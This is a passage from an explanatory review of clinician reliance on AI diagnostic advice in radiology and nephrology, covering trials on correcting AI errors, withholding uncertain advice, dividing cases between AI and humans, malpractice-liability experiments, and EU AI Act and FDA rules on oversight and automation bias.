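The second readers may have examined the AI's opinions more critically, or the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. They corrected 63% of its false alarms on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. Knowing the source did make some difference, as second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they were told whether the first reader was human or AI, and in 13.6% when they were not.

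The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a human had marked. They evidently gave the AI's boxes less weight whether the AI was right or wrong. This scepticism raises accuracy when most errors are false alarms, as they were here. Across all readings, the first readers raised 394 false alarms and missed 52 cancers. But it does more harm than good if each dismissed cancer matters much more than a false alarm. Disclosure doesn't seem to have caused the dismissals, because seven of the 13 happened with it and six without.

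### Feedback after a first answer in nephrology

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback from a language model on 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. The 53 doctors in the AI group gave their top three diagnoses for each written case, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. The other 44 worked without AI. The feedback appeared on every case, whether or not GPT-5 disagreed with the doctor.

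The correct diagnosis was among the top three in 57.5% of cases in the AI group and 37.2% in the other group. As in *From Tool to Teammate*, the doctors did worse than the model, which scored 77.1% on its own. Their main problem was under-reliance. They corrected 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had suggested the right diagnosis, a RAIR of 48%.

Only one doctor gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion. The researchers report this as 1 of 69, but the 69 appear to be all the initially correct answers, including those where GPT-5 was also correct. The RSR therefore can't be calculated from this figure.

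The doctors in the AI group were right in 25.4% of cases before they saw GPT-5's suggestions, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. This may be chance, or they may have put less effort into their first answers because they knew that help was coming. If they did, the rise from 25.4% to 57.5% overstates GPT-5's contribution, and the 20-percentage-point difference between the groups is a fairer estimate. The RAIR may also be too high, because an answer that took little effort is easier to abandon.

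### Withholding advice that is likely to mislead

Some advice does more harm than good, so software can hide it to reduce over-reliance. In 2023, researchers at Peking University Third Hospital asked 40 clinicians to look for torn knee ligaments on 200 MRI scans, with and without an AI. Each of the AI's diagnoses came with a confidence figure based on the AI's past accuracy. The AI raised the clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, correcting them in 833 readings and misleading them in 132.

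However, the clinicians did worse with the AI than without it on some scans where its output was in the uncertain middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern with chest X-rays. The clinicians in the knee study had been warned not to rely on low-confidence diagnoses, but the warning did not prevent these errors. In interviews afterwards, they denied that the AI had misled them.

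The researchers then identified the output levels at which the AI was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. This "risk zone" covered 16 of the 200 scans. They estimate that if the software had hidden the AI's diagnosis on those scans, the AI would have misled clinicians 77 times instead of 132 and corrected them 806 times instead of 833. Total mistakes would have fallen by about 9%, from 290 to 265.

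The researchers calculated this result rather than testing it in a trial, and they assumed that clinicians who received no advice would repeat the diagnosis they had made in the unaided round. They also tested the risk zone on the same readings they had used to find it, which tends to make a rule look better than it would on new cases.

#### When withholding pays

Hiding advice prevents clinicians from abandoning correct answers, but it also prevents them from correcting wrong ones. For any group of cases, it improves accuracy when:

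H × (1 − RSR) > A × RAIR

H is the share of cases in which only the clinician is initially right, and A is the share in which only the AI is right. The left side represents the correct answers clinicians would have given up, and the right side represents the mistakes they would have corrected. At the Barrett's endoscopists' rates of reliance, hiding advice would help only for types of case where the AI is right in less than about 44% of disagreements. An AI can be less accurate than usual on some type of case and still be right in well over 44% of disagreements, so withholding its advice whenever its confidence is somewhat low would do harm.

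A simulation by Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, supports the same general rule. It studied withholding AI advice to protect groups of patients for whom the AI is less accurate. Withholding helped when the human was more accurate than the AI, but showing all the advice was better when the AI was more accurate. With a realistic AI, withholding often made the results fairer as well.

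#### How people respond when an AI gives no advice

Withholding some advice can also change how people treat the rest. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this in the personal finance experiment mentioned earlier, in which 455 online participants each made eight decisions. For roughly half of them, the AI gave no advice on two decisions in the middle of the task. The researchers chose these two at random but had told participants that the AI would advise when its input was likely to be useful. They then measured how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

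Participants who rated their financial skills as high accepted 53.3% of recommendations if the AI had sometimes withheld advice and 38.2% if it had always given it. Among the other participants, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts also found the task less mentally demanding when the AI sometimes withheld advice. Their willingness to accept advice held steady in that condition but declined when the AI gave advice every time.

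These "experts" were the 30% of participants who rated their own skills highest, and participants' actual performance on the task did not predict their response. Physicians might react differently. The AI's advice was also never wrong, so the experiment can't show whether people who become more receptive to advice would also accept more bad advice. If radiologists responded like the self-rated experts, withholding the least useful advice could reduce under-reliance on the rest.

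Software that withholds advice must show when it does so. If a mammography tool leaves an image unmarked both when it finds nothing and when its result is uncertain, it could falsely reassure radiologists about the cases that need the most careful reading. PRAIM's "normal" tag avoided this problem because a missing tag meant that the AI had not cleared the mammogram.

### Giving each case or step to a human or an AI

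If clinicians are poor at weighing AI advice, hospitals could stop asking them to. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol argue for this in an editorial in *Radiology*. They say radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, so combining the two judgments leads to both under-reliance and over-reliance. Agarwal and colleagues similarly conclude that most X-rays should go to either the AI or a radiologist alone.

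RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three ways to divide work between AI and radiologists. The AI can summarize the patient's records before a radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can make the diagnosis first and leave the AI to draft the report and recommend follow-up. Or the hospital can divide the cases, for example by having the AI clear normal scans and radiologists read the rest. A hospital could switch between these arrangements, perhaps using one for chest X-rays overnight and another when teaching residents.

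Rajpurkar has also proposed a more specific rule, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they were unsure. This last step requires clinicians to know when they are likely to be wrong, and the Dutch interns described earlier were poor at that.

Dividing the cases shifts the task of calibration to whoever writes the rule. In the earlier example of 100 disputed lung nodules, a hospital could get 75 right by giving those in open lung to the AI and those near blood vessels to radiologists, but only if it already knew that the AI did badly near vessels. Dividing the steps still leaves some reliance on the AI, since a radiologist who reads its summary of the records may not notice that an earlier cancer is missing.

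#### What happens if nobody reads the normal scans

Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened in PRAIM if no radiologist had read the mammograms that the AI tagged as normal. The reading workload would have fallen by 57%. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. Radiologists found 20 of the AI group's 1,679 cancers among the tagged mammograms, and these would have been missed. These estimates depend on the same statistical adjustment as the main results.

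*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review of 21 studies, advises against relying on a negative AI result alone to rule out serious disease. A high negative predictive value offers little reassurance when disease is rare. The share of cancers that the AI tags as normal is a better measure of what it misses. In PRAIM, this was 45 of the 2,881 cancers found in the whole study, or 1.6%. The true share is unknown because some cancers may have been missed by both the AI and the radiologists. The figure also applies to only one product in one screening programme.

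Another objection is that a case with only one reader has nobody to catch that reader's mistakes. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* notes that human errors often come from fatigue or distraction, while AI errors often come from unfamiliar kinds of images or missing context. Because these errors overlap only partly, each reader can catch some of the other's mistakes. But a second reader can't correct an error that both make, as *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* points out about eye screening. Clinicians must also be willing to act on the second opinion, and the nephrologists left more than half of their correctable errors in place.

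The opinion article *Beyond autonomy* argues that medicine needs AI teammates rather than AI doctors, partly because experts have given up correct judgments when an AI disagreed. But that finding also supports having experts and AI work separately, because experts can't defer to an answer they never see.

Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to try these arrangements in pilot programmes first, measuring accuracy and patient outcomes, and they call for a way to certify AI systems for clinical use. A hospital that let an AI clear scans would also have to keep checking that the AI's accuracy had not declined. Radiologists in PRAIM found about one cancer in every 5,800 mammograms tagged as normal, so a hospital that checked a random tenth of 50,000 cleared mammograms would expect to find fewer than one missed cancer. To detect a decline, it would have to follow the women through a cancer registry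 or pool its results with other hospitals.

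## Liability, record-keeping and legal duties

Clinicians deciding whether to follow an AI's advice may think about who will be blamed for a mistake. Training, accuracy figures, feedback and reading protocols do not address this concern, because they all assume that clinicians want to follow advice when it is likely to be right. Suppose an AI flags a head scan on which the radiologist sees nothing wrong. If the radiologist reports the scan as normal and has missed a bleed, the patient's lawyer can point out that the AI found it. If the radiologist accepts a false flag, the patient has an unnecessary test and is unlikely to sue. The radiologist therefore has a legal reason to accept the flag even when it is probably wrong.

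Fear of liability could undo what an intervention has taught. A radiologist who has learned that a tool is usually wrong about nodules near blood vessels may still be afraid to overrule it there. Grayson Baird, who studies human factors in radiology at Brown University, says in Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

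This caution would burden patients with unnecessary recalls. In the earlier screening example, a radiologist who recalled every woman flagged only by the AI would find 11 more cancers but would also recall 447 healthy women.

### How mock jurors judged a missed brain bleed

Malpractice cases take years and usually end in private settlements, so researchers study liability by asking members of the public to judge invented cases. Michael Bernstein, Baird and colleagues published one such experiment in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Their 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The physician planned to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen a bleed, so the patient had a CT scan first. An AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no evidence of bleeding. The patient received the drug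 and suffered irreversible brain damage.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions of the story. In the single-read version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the double-read version, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had used the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use.

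According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient in the single-read version and 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the double-read version. The difference of 22 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The double-read figure was close to what the same researchers had found in earlier scenarios without AI.

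The experiment measured how people judge liability, not how accurately radiologists diagnose, and the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. The researchers expect a second read to reduce automation bias and "presumably" increase accuracy, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, but they did not test this. In AJMC's interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that testing it would require studies in which radiologists read the same cases under different workflows. The studies that have compared reading orders show no clear gain in accuracy from committing to a diagnosis first.

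A double read could even protect radiologists who rely too little on AI. The radiologist in the story rejected correct advice, and participants were more forgiving when the radiologist had already reached the same wrong answer. A hospital that adopted commitment-first reading for legal reasons might make it legally safer for radiologists to stick to a mistaken first answer, which was the most common error among endoscopists in the Barrett's study.

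It is unclear what the participants were giving credit for. AuntMinnie mentions that a single read might look like passive deference to the AI, but the radiologist who read the scan once had overruled it. Participants may have valued an independent first opinion, or simply that the radiologist had looked twice. A third version, in which the radiologist looked twice after seeing the flag, would help separate these explanations. The participants also judged a short written story online, whereas real jurors hear evidence and deliberate together.

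#### Agreeing with the AI, and knowing its error rate

Earlier experiments with the same case suggest why a radiologist might prefer to agree with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that the radiologist's defence was weakened if the AI had found the bleed that the radiologist missed. When the AI had missed it too, half the participants sided with the patient. That fell to a third when they were also told the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong.

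Bernstein thinks people expect too much of AI. He says participants who knew its error rate were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with it. Accuracy figures may therefore be useful in court as well as in the reading room. If radiologists knew a jury would be told that only one in ten AI flags is right, they would have less reason to accept every flag. Liability would then be a reason to disclose accuracy figures rather than withhold them, although the experiments tested jurors and can't show whether radiologists would read images differently.

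### Keeping the AI's result in the patient's record

A lawyer can use a clinician's disagreement with an AI only if there is evidence of it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether radiologists treat AI advice differently when they expect the hospital to keep it. Six radiologists looked at the same 90 chest X-rays, half from patients with lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. For each X-ray, they said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

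In the first session they had no AI. In each of the others they received results from what they believed was a different AI program, but the researchers had made up the results and had deliberately made 12 of the 90 wrong. The experimenter told the radiologists in one session that the AI's results would not be saved, and in the other two that they would. In the last session, a box also marked the suspicious area on X-rays that the AI called abnormal. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had partly seen through the story. The other five made these errors on the 12 X-rays with wrong results:

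| Session | Missed cancers, AI said "normal" (4 X-rays) | False alarms, AI said "abnormal" (8 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong advice greatly increased both missed cancers and false alarms, whether or not the radiologists expected the advice to be kept. Expecting it to be kept increased these errors much less. Its effect on missed cancers could be due to chance, while its effect on false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The study had only five radiologists, and the differences amount to about one reading in 20 for missed cancers and two readings in 40 for false alarms, so both need confirmation in a larger study. The box may also have reduced errors, but the session with the box always came last, so practice could explain some of the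 improvement.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when its result is on record. Their participants faced no risk of a lawsuit, so the effect could be larger in practice. However, the comparison of kept and deleted results focuses on wrong advice. If the radiologists also ignored correct advice more often when they expected the result to be deleted, they had become less willing to follow the AI without getting better at judging it.

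Deleting the AI's results would also make it impossible to calculate RAIR and RSR. Commitment-first software saves these results with the radiologist's first and final answers, but this creates other legal risks. When the AI disagrees with the first answer, the record will show either that the radiologist changed the diagnosis, which is evidence that they doubted the first one, or that they overruled the AI. A hospital could keep these records for quality control, separate from the patient's file, but local law would determine whether a court could still demand them.

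### The duty to support AI literacy in the EU

Hospitals in the European Union that use AI systems have a legal duty to support their staff's AI literacy. This duty comes from Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025 to companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them. Article 4 originally required them to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. On 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this to a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Organisations must consider their staff's experience and training, the setting, and the people on whom they will use the system, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

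A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the new duty as a binding "obligation of means", so a hospital must make an effort but does not have to achieve a particular result. EU lawmakers had concluded that the earlier, stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden especially on smaller enterprises.

Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the Act's definition of AI literacy, which covers the skills and knowledge needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A radiologist could have all of this and still be unable to tell a tool's correct flags from its false ones. Wrong advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan after twenty hours of AI-literacy training. Yet a hospital could probably show compliance with Article 4 by producing its course materials and attendance list.

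### Automation bias in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act deals with reliance more directly. Providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limitations, interpret their output and override it. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. An independent guide to the amendments, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists no change to this article.

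There is no matching provision on under-reliance. A company might respond to Article 14 with an on-screen reminder that the AI makes mistakes, which could lead clinicians to reject both correct and wrong advice more often. Or the reminder may have little effect, since a similar warning did not prevent errors in the Peking University knee study.

The Omnibus postponed Article 14 and the other duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Those laws include the medical device regulations, so the later date applies to diagnostic AI that is high-risk because it needs an independent assessment as a medical device.

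Many tools may not have to comply even then. A company that lawfully put a product on the market before the cut-off date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the product's design. The European Commission can also limit Article 14 for medical devices if the device regulations already give equal or better protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify where those limits apply.

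Article 26 will separately require hospitals that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence" (quoted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*). A hospital could try to establish that competence by testing how radiologists respond to correct and incorrect AI advice, but neither Article 4 nor Article 14 requires proof that training or information has changed anyone's reliance.

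### What the FDA recommends

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device unless it meets four legal criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The guidance is not legally binding, and its advice on disclosure is for developers who want their software to be exempt. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exemption, so mammography AI and other image classifiers are still regulated as devices, under separate requirements that the guidance does not cover. The exemption is more relevant to tools that suggest diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory values.

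To be exempt, software must allow clinicians to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they rely mainly on their own judgment. FDA recommends a plain-language description of how the software works, the data behind it and its results in clinical validation studies. Clinicians should be able to see whether those data resemble their own patients and whether the software's performance is untested or varies widely in some groups. The output should also flag problems with the individual case, such as missing or unexpected data. Together, these recommendations resemble a model facts label with patient-specific warnings added.

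Automation bias affects which software FDA is willing to exempt from device regulation. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) say that this bias increases in urgent situations, when clinicians don't have time to consider other information. Software that raises an alarm for a possible stroke or sepsis therefore remains a device.

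FDA also treats a list of possible diagnoses as support for the clinician's judgment. A single specific diagnosis normally fails the criteria, though FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But Spitzer and colleagues' results with GPT-4 suggest that a list does not necessarily make clinicians more independent.

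Developers can follow all the recommendations for independent review without testing whether the information makes clinicians better at judging the advice. The figures they publish could be accurate and still have no effect on reliance.

### What radiology departments do in practice

Departments have to choose their own workflow, and Bernstein says each must weigh the extra reading time of a double read against the legal protection it offers. The German screening programme held back its alerts until a radiologist had read the mammogram as normal, whereas the US health system showed its alerts for lung clots from the start.

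The studies of these two systems measured cancer detection and how often radiologists rejected the AI's findings, but not whether the workflow made them better at judging the AI's advice.

Penda Health came closest with its count of unresolved red alerts, but the count came from primary care and can't be used to tell whether clinicians judged well or just obeyed the alerts. European radiology departments may already be planning training because of Article 4, and they could use it to get better evidence. A department could train half of its radiologists a few months before the rest, and compare both groups' RAIR and RSR on the same test set before the second group is trained.
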